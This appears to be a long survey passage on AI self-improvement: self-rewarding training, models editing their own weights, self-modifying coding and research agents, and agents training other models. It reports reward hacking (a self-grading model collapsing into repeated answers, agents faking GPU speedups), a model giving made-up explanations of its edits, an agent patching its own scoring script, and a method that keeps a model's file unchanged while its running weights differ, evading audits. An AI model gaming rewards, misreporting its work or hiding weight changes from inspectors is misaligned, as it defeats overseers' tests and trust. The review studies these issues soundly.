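| Share of questions with a right majority | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Agreement with the majority |
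|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 54% | 70% | Rises from about 60% to 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Rises from about 60% to 100% |
| 30% | 46% | 30% | Rises from about 60% to 100% |

The model scores itself by agreement with the majority. This score follows the same path whether accuracy rises, stays level or falls. Even in the first row, the model ends up always wrong on 30% of the questions, which it had previously answered correctly two times in five.

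In practice, majority voting has worked well on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, although most other models gained a little. In a follow-up test, the trained model's average attempt also beat the original model's majority vote on every benchmark. The two-answer example can't produce that result because it treats questions separately. In the experiments, practice on one question could help with another, and the majority answers became more accurate as training went on. Wang and colleagues caution that some studies in this line of work found gains even from spurious rewards, and that other researchers warn models may have memorised test material.

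Zuo and colleagues also explain why voting can help on hard problems where most labels are wrong. Early in training on AIME, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were scattered, and the most common answer made up 16.6% of the total, so most wrong attempts didn't match the wrong label and correctly received 0. But when a question's label is wrong, only wrong attempts are rewarded on that question.

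Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran a similar loop for longer. They trained the same 7-billion-weight model on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on separate competition problems. On two collections, its best scores matched those of a model trained with the correct answers. On the third, DAPO, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with correct answers, peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The self-assigned reward jumped as accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree with the majority. The researchers could avoid the collapse by stopping early, but they needed a small set of problems with correct answers to know when to stop.

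Several papers from 2026 try to make voting safer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards a majority answer only if agreement is strong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that voting discards the information in minority answers, which are sometimes correct. Neither idea deals with a large majority that is wrong, which can look highly reliable. Wang and colleagues argue that a system generally can't identify such a majority without outside supervision. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an outside check, which can correct a popular wrong answer before its share of the votes grows over successive rounds. Chen and colleagues describe the same shift toward outside checks in work on models that revise their own drafts, where almost all new systems base their criticism on something external, such as running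 code or looking up documents.

### Judging has to be easier than producing

Rubrics and votes succeed under the same condition, which researchers usually summarise by saying that judging must be easier than producing. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea into a measurement. Let J(f) be the true average quality of the answers from a model f. Let f[g] be the same model's answers after a judge g has filtered them or given more weight to those it scores highly. The generation-verification gap is

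gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f)

In self-rewarding, f and g are the same model. Suppose it writes 100 answers, of which 40 are right. As judge, it keeps 32 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. Of the 56 it keeps, 57% are right, compared with 40% of the original 100, so the gap is 17 percentage points. If it kept half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the gap would be zero. If it kept 24 right answers and 48 wrong ones, the gap would be about −7 points. The same formula applies to majority voting. In the two-answer example with 101 votes, the gap is +38 points when the model is right 60% of the time and −38 points when it is right 40% of the time.

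A positive gap isn't quite enough for improvement. The model's answers must vary in quality, or the judge has nothing to choose between, and training must reproduce the filtered answers faithfully. If training loses at most ε of their quality, then

J(next model) − J(current model) ≥ gap − ε

Song and colleagues measured the gap by drawing 128 answers to each question from models of several families. On mathematics, weak models such as Llama 2 with 7 billion weights had no positive gap under almost any method of judging, even though they solved some of the problems. Under some methods, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining. This suggests stronger models have more to gain from grading themselves, at least on tasks of this kind.

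When they repeated the loop, the gap shrank to about zero within a few rounds, at a rate that didn't depend on the model's strength. The example above suggests one reason. After one perfect round of training, 43% of the model's answers are still wrong, but they are all of the kinds the judge accepts, so it will reject none of them if it makes the same decisions again.

The gap also depends on the subject. Most models in the study couldn't improve on tasks that required recalling information. *The Future of Facts* (2026) used invented facts to control how often each one appeared in training. It found a robust gap, but only within a certain range of exposure. It also notes earlier work in which models were better at producing answers than at judging them, which would make the gap negative.

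### A guarantee about consistency

A theoretical result from 2026 appears to offer something stronger. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study a loop in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The model therefore rewards the answers it already finds likely. Their proof rests on three main assumptions:

- The best possible result of each update is a model that training is able to reach.
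- In every round and for every prompt, the model gives its most likely answer a probability of at least c, which is greater than zero.
- That answer always leads the runner-up by a margin of at least γ, measured in logarithms.

Let y* be the final model's most likely answer to a prompt x, n the number of examples per round and T the number of rounds. Let κ₀ describe how unsure the original model was, as the average of 1 divided by the probability of its most likely answer. If that probability is always 1 in 100, κ₀ is 100. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives y* a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

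(1 / (γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with each round, so a poor start matters less and less. What remains falls in proportion to 1/√n. Fu and colleagues also prove that a single round can't reliably overcome a poor start. In the hardest cases, the failure rate after one round is at least on the order of √(κ₀/n).

None of these quantities refers to the correct answer, because y* is whichever answer the model assigns the highest probability. A model that gave one wrong answer to every question with complete confidence would satisfy the theorem's conclusion, and the collapsed model in the DAPO experiment came close to doing so. The theorem explains how self-rewarding can make a model consistent, but concluding that the model also becomes more accurate requires assuming that its most likely answers tend to be right. The proof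 also uses a simple reward rather than the written rubric of Yuan and colleagues, so the result applies only loosely to their method.

### Research tasks without an answer key

Mathematics problems at least have correct answers that researchers can use afterwards to see whether self-grading worked. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, tried self-grading on open-ended research projects, such as testing a trading strategy or comparing methods of protein design. Their method, MASS, uses one model, Qwen3.6-27B, in every role:

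1. The model writes a workflow, a prompt that divides a project among several copies of itself and sets out what each copy should report.
2. The copies carry out the project, and the model compares the result with the best one so far.
3. The model uses that feedback to revise the workflow, and the cycle repeats.
4. The copies carry out each project 18 times under the best workflow. The model ranks the results, and the researchers fine-tune it on records of the top runs, with the workflow removed from the prompt.

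The researchers ran the whole process twice, using eight training projects. Two models that took no part in the training, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then judged the results on three new projects. They preferred the once-trained model's work to the original model's in 53.9% of decided comparisons, and the twice-trained model's work to the original's in 69.9%. The second cycle helped more than the first, but three projects are too few to establish a trend.

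Results on the public benchmarks were more uneven. The score on MLR-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, rose from 1.58 to 2.40. ScienceAgentBench rose from 28.7% to 31.8%, a gain not much larger than the variation between runs, and DSBench hardly moved. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the score fell from 37.3 to 35.2. However, the trained model scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per output token on the four research benchmarks.

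The model's agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 91% and then 93%, without any training on judgements. The Meta-Rewarding grader also came to agree more often with GPT-4 about which answers were better, even as it became more generous with its scores. However, the outside judges in both studies are language models too, and may share some of the grader's biases. In the workflow search, replacing only the grader with GPT-5.5 helped less than also replacing the model that revised the workflows, so grading was not the main obstacle. The search was also unstable, and good workflows were sometimes followed by much worse ones.

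The model learned, in part, how to organize its work. With no workflow in the prompt, the original model handed part of a project to another copy in 1 of 110 runs, and the twice-trained model did so in 87. The original model had already done better on most of the projects when given a good workflow. Part of MASS's effect was therefore to train into the weights an ability that a tester could have elicited from the original model with a better scaffold.

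### Reading a self-assigned score from outside

If a company reports that its model's average grade for its own work has risen from 4.1 to 4.7, an outsider can't tell whether the answers improved, the grader became more generous, or the model learned to exploit a weakness in the grader. In the Meta-Rewarding experiment, drift in the grading alone was enough to produce a rise of that size. In the DAPO experiment, the self-assigned reward rose most sharply just as the model lost its ability to do mathematics.

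A flat score from a model's own grader is poor evidence that the model has reached a limit. In Meta-Rewarding, the grader came to give the original model's answers more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room for higher scores. Over the next two rounds, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 still rose from 32.7% to 39.4%. Scores near the maximum can themselves stop the training loop, because answers with equal scores can't be paired as better and worse for training. A grader that becomes stricter could also hide progress by giving better answers the same scores as before.

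Outsiders can learn more by holding either the answers or the grader fixed. If the new grader rescores a stored set of old answers, any change in the average score is drift in the grader. If a verifier outside the loop grades the new model's answers to problems it has never trained on, the result doesn't depend on the model's own grading. When no exact verifier exists, several judges with different known biases are better than one, and people should check a sample of their decisions.

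Even when an outside test confirms that a model has stopped improving, the cause may be the grader. Song and colleagues found that different ways of judging answers accepted noticeably different sets, and that combining them could bring further improvement. A system that has stopped improving under its own rubric may start again if it gets access to a test suite, a search tool or a second model, so it may be able to reach a capability well above the level at which it stopped.

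## Can a model change its own weights?

In the loops described so far, the model supplied training data or scores, and a training program written by people turned them into new weights. Some recent experiments let the model choose the training settings as well. In others, the model writes code that replaces numbers in its own weights, without any training.

### Choosing its own training

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, introduced a method called SEAL. The model writes a "self-edit", which consists of training examples, training settings or both. An optimizer, the algorithm that shifts the weights during training, then applies it. Each round has four steps:

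1. The model reads something new, such as a passage of text, and writes several self-edits.
2. For each self-edit, a program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model.
3. The program tests each copy on questions about the new material.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the self-edits that helped, so that it writes better ones in the next round.

If w is the current set of weights and d is a self-edit, the second step produces w′ = Train(w, d). In the basic version, d earns a reward of 1 if w′ does better than w on the questions, and 0 otherwise. The fourth step applies the ReST-EM procedure to self-edits instead of solutions. The Train procedure stays fixed. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system, but that SEAL limits it to data and settings.

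The main experiment tested whether a model with 7 billion weights could learn facts from short passages and later answer questions about them without seeing the passages. For each passage, the model wrote a list of implications to train on.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the original model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
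| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications written after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After two rounds, the small model's implications were slightly more useful to it than those of the much larger GPT-4.1. But the original model did even better without SEAL training when Zweiger and colleagues asked it for a "long list" of implications, reaching 49.3%. Asking it to rewrite the passage in several ways gave 49.4%, and SEAL training raised that to 55.6%. Across five prompts, two rounds of SEAL training added between 2.5 and 11.4 points. So the training helped, but a tester could have obtained much of the headline gain by changing one sentence of the prompt.

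In the second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose settings for training on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. The settings included the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and whether to add rotated or resized copies of the examples. After SEAL training, its choices led to a correct answer in 72.5% of attempts, up from 20% before. The test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings. With settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight.

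SEAL requires a lot of computation because the only way to score a self-edit is to train a model on it and test the result, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round of the passage experiment needed 750 of these runs and took about six hours on two high-end processors. SEAL also needs questions with reference answers for every passage.

Another problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what a model learned earlier. Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a series of passages, updated it after each one and retested it on all the earlier ones. Its scores on these fell gradually as updates accumulated but did not collapse. SEAL rewards a self-edit only for its effect on the current passage, so the reward does not discourage forgetting.

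### Editing weights without training

In November 2026, several groups changed model weights without using an optimizer. *Unilateral Adoption of LLM-Written Policy Weights in a Multi-UAV Aerial Base Station Game* (2026) summarizes a blog post by Takehi and colleagues in which a frontier model edited 131,072 weights of a small language model, raising its score on a mathematics benchmark from 7.9% to 48.1%. The frontier model was much stronger than the model it edited, so the result left open whether a model could improve itself this way.

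Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, tested this with Qwen3.5, a family of openly available models. At the start of a session, the model received its own graded answers to 256 practice problems in mathematics. At each turn, it could do one of three things:

- run Python code that reads or replaces its weights
- answer practice problems with the original weights, the edited weights or both
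- read its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text

Each session allowed 20 forward passes and 200 code runs. A "forward pass" here meant one request, which could cover up to 128 answers in the main experiment, rather than the usual single run of a network. The software blocked gradients, which an optimizer uses to adjust each weight, and rejected any code that called an optimizer. It also blocked some shortcuts, such as multiplying a whole matrix by a constant. The model doing the reasoning edited only the copy it was testing, so its own weights stayed the same.

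The model judged its edits with a paired test, in which the original and edited weights answer the same problems from the same random seeds. For problem i, let dᵢ be the share of correct answers with the edit minus the share without it. Over m problems, the estimated effect and its standard error are

δ = (1/m) Σ dᵢ

SE = √[ Σ (dᵢ − δ)² / (m(m − 1)) ]

Pairing removes most of the noise that comes from some problems being harder than others. Some noise remains because the same weights and seed can still produce slightly different answers on two runs.

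In the main experiment, the software also tested each finished edit on 256 reserved practice problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it. Fan and colleagues evaluated submitted edits on 490 unseen problems with eight answers each, using a statistical test they had chosen in advance. They report all of the first eight sessions with the largest model, which has 27 billion weights.

| Session | Outcome | Change on reserved problems, in points | Change on unseen problems, in points (95% interval) |
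|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submitted an edit | +2.5 | +0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| 2 | Submitted an edit | +6.6 | +4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
| 3, 4 and 7 | Rejected every edit it tried | – | – |
| 5 and 6 | Withdrew its edit after the check | +0.2 each | – |
| 8 | Submitted an edit | +2.5 | +6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |

The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. That gain is too large to explain by picking the luckiest of eight sessions, and session 2 also produced a clear gain. If the five withdrawals count as zero, the average gain was about 1.4 points per session. Withdrawing also mattered because it left the model no worse off than before. But the model's check was a poor guide to which edit was best. It measured a much larger gain for session 2's edit than for session 8's, but session 8's edit did better on the unseen problems, perhaps because the check cut answers off at 4,096 tokens and the final evaluation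 allowed 16,384.

These sessions used only the kind of computation needed to run a model, and each took a few hours on a single processor. A rule that defines training as gradient descent would not cover them.

### What the edits did

In session 8, the model changed a setting called the time-step bias by 0.5 in all 48 of its linear-attention layers. Each of these layers keeps a running summary of the text so far, in which older material gradually fades. According to the model's explanation, the change makes the summary fade faster, so long reasoning is less likely to get stuck.

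Session 2 edited the two matrices through which layer 63 writes its output. The model compared its hidden states on answers that had finished with those on answers that had run out of tokens, and calculated the direction u that separated them. It then replaced each matrix W with

W′ = W − 5uuᵀW

Since u has length 1, uᵀW′ = −4uᵀW. The edit therefore reverses the part of the output along u, makes it four times as large, and leaves the rest unchanged.

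Both edits targeted the same fault. The original model ran out of tokens on a third of its answers, and those answers counted as wrong. Readers can also use Fan and colleagues' figures to calculate how accurate the model was when it did finish.

| | Original model | Session 2 edit | Session 8 edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran out of tokens | 33.6% | 28.8% | 26.1% |
| Correct, out of all answers | 57.2% | 61.3% | 63.8% |
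| Correct, out of finished answers | 86.1% | 86.1% | 86.3% |

Accuracy among finished answers hardly changed, so the gain came almost entirely from the model finishing more often. This looks more like better use of existing ability than new mathematical ability. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers got stuck in a loop, repeating the same text until they reached the token limit. Most of the other unfinished answers were just too long, and the original model would probably have finished some of them correctly with a higher limit. More tokens wouldn't help a looping answer, but a scaffold could detect the repetition and start again.

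However, a crude edit that made the model stop early would probably have lowered accuracy among finished answers, and this one did not. In a preliminary test, seven problems were solved only by the model with session 8's edit, in both of two runs, and its advantage on all seven held up with 16 new seeds. At a fixed token limit, the edited model is more capable and needs no extra computation per answer. The experiment shows that C(w, e) rose when the weights changed and the set-up e stayed the same. It does not rule out that the original weights could reach the new score under a different set-up.

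The evaluation of these edits also used only mathematics problems, so it can't show whether the model got worse at other tasks. That is a real possibility when a change affects every linear-attention layer.

### Repairing a damaged copy

An edit can fail because the model is bad at editing, or because no simple edit would help. To separate these causes, Fan and colleagues created a fault that they knew an edit could fix. In a copy of the 27-billion-weight model, they overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random noise 200 times as large as the normal spread of the matrix's values. The copy then solved none of its test problems. They asked the undamaged model to repair the copy, telling it only that some values were corrupt.

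The model's first attempts targeted the wrong layers and made things worse. It then compared the largest value in each output matrix with the typical value. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most about 162 in every other matrix. The model capped all values at 15 times the typical size in that matrix and in 19 others it suspected. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of 200 unseen problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

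The 19 extra changes did harm. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55.0%. The repair also raised accuracy across six image benchmarks from 7.3% to 70.2%, although the model had tested it only on text. The undamaged model scored 84.3% on those benchmarks.

This is good evidence that the model can find a fault by inspecting weights and testing explanations. But the fault was easy to recognise once the model looked at the right statistic, and weaker noise had barely affected the copy's accuracy. The repair also didn't recover the original values. It shrank the random ones enough to stop them disrupting the rest of the network, which still held nearly all of the model's ability. Because an intact model diagnosed and repaired the copy, the experiment doesn't show that a damaged model can diagnose itself.

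### The effect of model size

Fan and colleagues gave the same tasks to smaller models in the family, and none succeeded. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. About 90% of its code runs failed, and it described itself as having no neural network weights to change. The 4-billion-weight model tested its edits 17 times, and each time the edited version solved nothing while the original solved 40% to 50%. It kept adding changes and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not detect a loss of accuracy. None of the three models repaired a damaged copy.

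Fan and colleagues conclude from this that the ability "emerges with scale", but the comparison is limited because each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights, with answers of up to 16,384 tokens. Under those same conditions, the 27-billion-weight model also withdrew its edit. It first submitted a successful edit, worth 1.1 points on unseen problems, in a session with a 4,096-token limit, where faster tests let it run 15 instead of 5. The larger gains came later, in the eight sessions with the extra check. The smaller models were noticeably worse at using their test results, but nobody knows how they would have done with the same number of chances.

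*Self-WSP* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that size is essential. It describes a model with only 0.8 billion weights that edited itself while a fixed program decided which edits to keep. Accuracy rose about fivefold on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and more than threefold on the harder MATH500. The model often edited whichever matrices came first in the list, and gave made-up explanations. Random edits, filtered in the same way, did equally well on GSM8K but not on MATH500. The best single random edit also matched the simpler of two GPT-6 Astra edits published by Takehi and colleagues. A good filter can therefore produce much of the improvement that a reader might credit to the model's understanding of its weights.

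### Whether the gains build up

Fan and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can sometimes improve itself once, but it provides no evidence that such improvements compound. Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one instead of adding to it. Fan and colleagues describe the accuracy of the model in use as only rising over the sessions, and it did rise, from 57.2% to 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. But the sessions differed only in the random seed for the model's turns, so their order has no significance. Three different results in random order have a one in six chance of rising each time.

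In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), the edited model wrote the next edit. In each of five generations, eight separate sessions of the current model each proposed one edit to its weights, without using gradients. A program tested all eight edits on 500 mathematics problems that the model couldn't read. If the best edit improved the score at all, the program merged it into the weights, and the resulting model began the next generation.

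On the 500 problems used for selection, accuracy rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, with successive gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 points. These figures are probably too high, because picking the best of eight noisy scores favours edits that happened to do well on those problems. On a separate set of 500 problems not used for selection, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts rose from 82.6% to 84.8%.

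Zhang and Li give no margin of error for the gain of 1.45 points on the separate set. Fan and colleagues' evaluation used a similar number of problems and twice as many answers to each, and its 95% intervals extended about 1.5 points either side of the estimate. By that rough comparison, the true gain could be close to zero. Zhang and Li also say that the editor improves along with the model, but they did not compare the improved model with the original as editors of the same weights, so their results can't show that a better solver of mathematics problems is also a better editor. The gains did not accelerate from one generation to the next.

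### Updating a model without changing its file

Repeated updates also cause a problem for anyone who relies on test results, because each update normally produces a new file of weights that no longer matches the one testers examined. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model repeatedly while its released file stays exactly the same.

The method depends on rounding. To save memory, developers often store each weight as one of 16 codes, with a scale shared by a block of weights. A range of nearby values rounds to the same code, and Liu and colleagues call this range a cell. Suppose the stored value is 0.30 and everything between 0.25 and 0.36 rounds to it. The running model can then use 0.33 instead, and rounding still gives the original code.

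Let ŵ be the stored value and M the distance from it to the nearer edge of the cell, with a small safety margin. The weight in use is

w = ŵ + M · tanh(z)

where z is a number that training sets. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so w can't leave the cell, whatever the training does. The changes go into a separate file, and deleting that file restores the released model.

Ordinary gradient training sets z, and the researchers chose the facts that the models learned. These experiments therefore don't show a model deciding what to change, despite the phrase "update their own weights" in the paper's subtitle. They matter here because the same mechanism could store a change that a model had chosen.

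On several published models, the method stored 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts. Liu and colleagues then tested sequences of updates and found the same forgetting seen with SEAL. After five later updates, a model retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first task. Mixing samples of the earlier material into each new round of training raised this to 84.8%.

Successive updates also run out of room, because each one usually leaves the weight closer to the edge of its cell. In tests on a model with 1.7 billion weights, each update left about 78% to 85% of the previous room. At 80% per update, about a quarter of the original room remains after six updates. Rounding the weights again restores the room but changes some of the stored codes, which creates a new file.

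The longest test on a larger model, with 8 billion weights, covered six tasks and rounded the weights again after every second task. In two runs, the model still retained at the end at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier task. But it became much worse at learning, with recall of newly taught material falling from 76% on the first task to 38% on the last in one run, and from 82% to 45% in the other. Each re-rounding changed about a third of the stored codes, so the file stayed the same for only two tasks at a time. General ability also fell over the full cycle, by 13.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and by 3.0 to 4.7 points on three other benchmarks.

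Liu and colleagues state that test results for the released model do not apply to the updated one, because the updated model behaves differently. Comparing the released file with its published version would reveal no change, since the new knowledge is stored in a separate file. An inspector who wants to know whether the tested weights are still in use has to examine the weights the running model applies.

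## Can AI agents rewrite their own code or train other models?

An agent can rewrite its scaffold while its weights stay fixed, so a system may perform much better than it did in the test even if an inspector confirms that it still runs on the tested weights. An agent can also train a different model, which leaves its own weights unchanged but produces new weights that nobody has tested.

### A coding agent that edits itself

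The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from a deliberately simple coding agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave this agent two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. They then ran a search for 80 rounds, each producing one new agent:

1. A program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
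2. The parent analyses logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for its code.
3. The parent writes that feature into its code, which creates a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The archive keeps mediocre agents because a change that brings no benefit at first may make a later improvement possible.

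On SWE-bench, a set of tasks that involve changing existing Python software, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, better ways of handling long sessions and a form of peer review.

The language models inside the agents did not change. In the SWE-bench experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet both rewrote the agents and solved the tasks, so the same weights scored 30 points higher with a scaffold that the system had written. The 20% score correctly measured the simple agent but underestimated what its weights could do. The 50% score may be slightly too high, since the search used SWE-bench to decide which agents to build on. However, Zhang and colleagues report that the new features also helped with other models, benchmarks and tasks.

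A comparison run tested whether the improved agents were also better at making further improvements. In this run, the original simple agent made every edit, even as the agents in the archive improved. The search in which agents edited themselves did better, which is evidence that some of the gains in coding carried over to self-editing.

But the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, which people had written. *Hyperagents* (2026) adds that the procedure for turning test results into instructions for the next edit was also handcrafted and fixed. Progress therefore depended on coding skill being useful for self-modification. In the *Hyperagents* system, that procedure is part of the program the agent can rewrite, so the agent can change both how it does its tasks and how it generates future changes.

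### A research agent that improves over eight days

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to AI research in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their system, AIDE², comes from the company Weco AI and has two loops, one inside the other.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives some working code and a score to improve. The code might train a machine-learning model, for example. The agent tries one version after another until it has spent a fixed amount of money, then submits the version it considers best. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. A program tests the rewritten agent on a range of tasks and gives it the grade

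g(a) = (1/T) Σ r(x̂ₜ)

where a is the research agent, T is the number of tasks, x̂ₜ is the solution it submits for task t, and r is that solution's score on private data. The research agent sees only a public score while it works, which makes it harder to raise the grade by exploiting flaws in the test. The fixed budget means that a rewrite can't win just by spending more. If the grade beats the best so far, the new agent becomes the starting point for the next rewrite.

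One run lasted eight days and included 99 attempted rewrites. Seven of them set a new best grade, raising it from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE-human, a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Grades also improved in two other runs, but with only two and four accepted rewrites.

Most of the accepted changes were practical engineering. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and put the full history of its attempts into nearly every prompt. The final agent divides its effort among five general strategies. Every five steps, it takes the best solution found so far and tries to improve it with a different strategy. Its prompts also contain a short summary instead of the full history, which made them about 7 times shorter on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget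 pays for more attempts.

Another change to the agent's code affected the test itself. For one task, a single failed test case made the scoring script crash on all the others, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the patch means that rewriting the agent's code could change how its private evaluation ran, so part of the rise in the grade may come from better scoring instead of better research.

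The patch can't explain the results on four benchmarks that played no part in the search. The final agent matched or beat AIDE-human on all of them. Three covered kinds of work that the search had included, such as machine-learning engineering. The fourth was in a field the search had not covered, and the agents had to make a physics-based weather-forecasting program more accurate. On this benchmark, the two improved agents tested found nearly the same good solution in every run, while AIDE-human and the original agent each found a comparable one at most once in three runs. The improvement wasn't steady, however. An agent from the middle of the search beat the final one on two of the four benchmarks.

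Srikanth and colleagues also looked for reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured score without achieving what the score is meant to represent. They asked the agents to speed up small programs that run on graphics processors. The agents could see how fast each program ran in isolation. The researchers then put the programs into complete training runs to measure how much of the speedup remained.

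| Agent | Cases of reward hacking, out of 38 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | About 21 | 55% |
| Middle of the search | About 15 | 39% |
| Final | About 12 | 32% |
| AIDE-human | About 15 | 39% |

The fall from the original agent to the final one is fairly large, but the final agent's advantage over AIDE-human is only about three cases. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that private data will decide the score, which may have helped. Srikanth and colleagues did not establish which rewrites caused the change.

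### Whether the improved agent is a better improver

In the AIDE² paper's main run, AIDE-human wrote all 99 rewrites using Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it was improving ran on a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash. AIDE-human itself did not change as the research agent got better, so the run was not recursive in the sense used here, despite the paper's title.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the missing step separately, in what they call an ignition test. They gave the best agent from the first half of the run the job of rewriting agents. Over three runs of 50 steps, it reached an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for AIDE-human from the same starting point. The improved agent seemed to get there in about 20 steps, instead of AIDE-human's 40, but three runs each were too few to show that the difference in speed was real.

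The Darwin Gödel Machine gave a more positive result, but against an easier baseline. Its improved agents had to be better editors than the simple agent they started from, whereas AIDE²'s agent had to beat one that people had refined for two years. The experiments suggest that an agent can become better at making improvements than its original version, and that AIDE²'s agent could make them about as well as a strong agent built by people. Neither experiment shows that each generation improves the next one faster.

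Even a one-off gain can cause problems for anyone relying on a capability test. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points out that AI companies' safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training. If an agent rewrites its scaffold between training runs, nobody might assess the result. AIDE² overtook AIDE-human on its own tasks in eight days, without a training run that would have prompted a new test.

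### Agents that train other models

A scaffold can only make better use of a model's existing weights, while training can improve the weights themselves. Agents can now do much of the work of training other models.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents can train other models. An agent receives a base model that has only been through pretraining, and has ten hours on one H100, a high-end AI processor, to raise the model's score on a particular test. The agent gets internet access but no training data or starter code. Renting the processor for one attempt costs up to about $30.

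The four base models have 1.7 to 4 billion weights each, and pairing them with seven tests gives 28 combinations. The agent may not train on test questions, change the evaluation software or start from any other model. Another AI agent checks its code for violations of the rules on data and models, and a run that breaks these rules receives the base model's original score.

The overall score gives each test the weight

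wᵢ ∝ 1 / (officialᵢ − baseᵢ)

where officialᵢ is the average score of the versions that the models' developers trained for general use, and baseᵢ is the average score of the untrained base models. A test on which the developers themselves made little progress therefore counts for more. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science make up 45% of the total, and function calling, in which a model has to write correct instructions for software tools, makes up only 7%.

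In March 2026, the best agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 23.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six months earlier, had scored 9.9. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports later results, in which the best general-purpose agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 36.2. TrainExplorer itself, a scaffold for training models, scored 39.0 using GLM-5.2.

| Test | Base models | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Official versions |
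|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
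| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

In March, the best general-purpose agent closed 36% of the gap between the base models' score and the official versions' score. In the later comparison, the best agent closed 66%. On one base model, SmolLM3-3B, GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap. The base model scored 4.5, the version trained by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5, and the official version scored 44.8.

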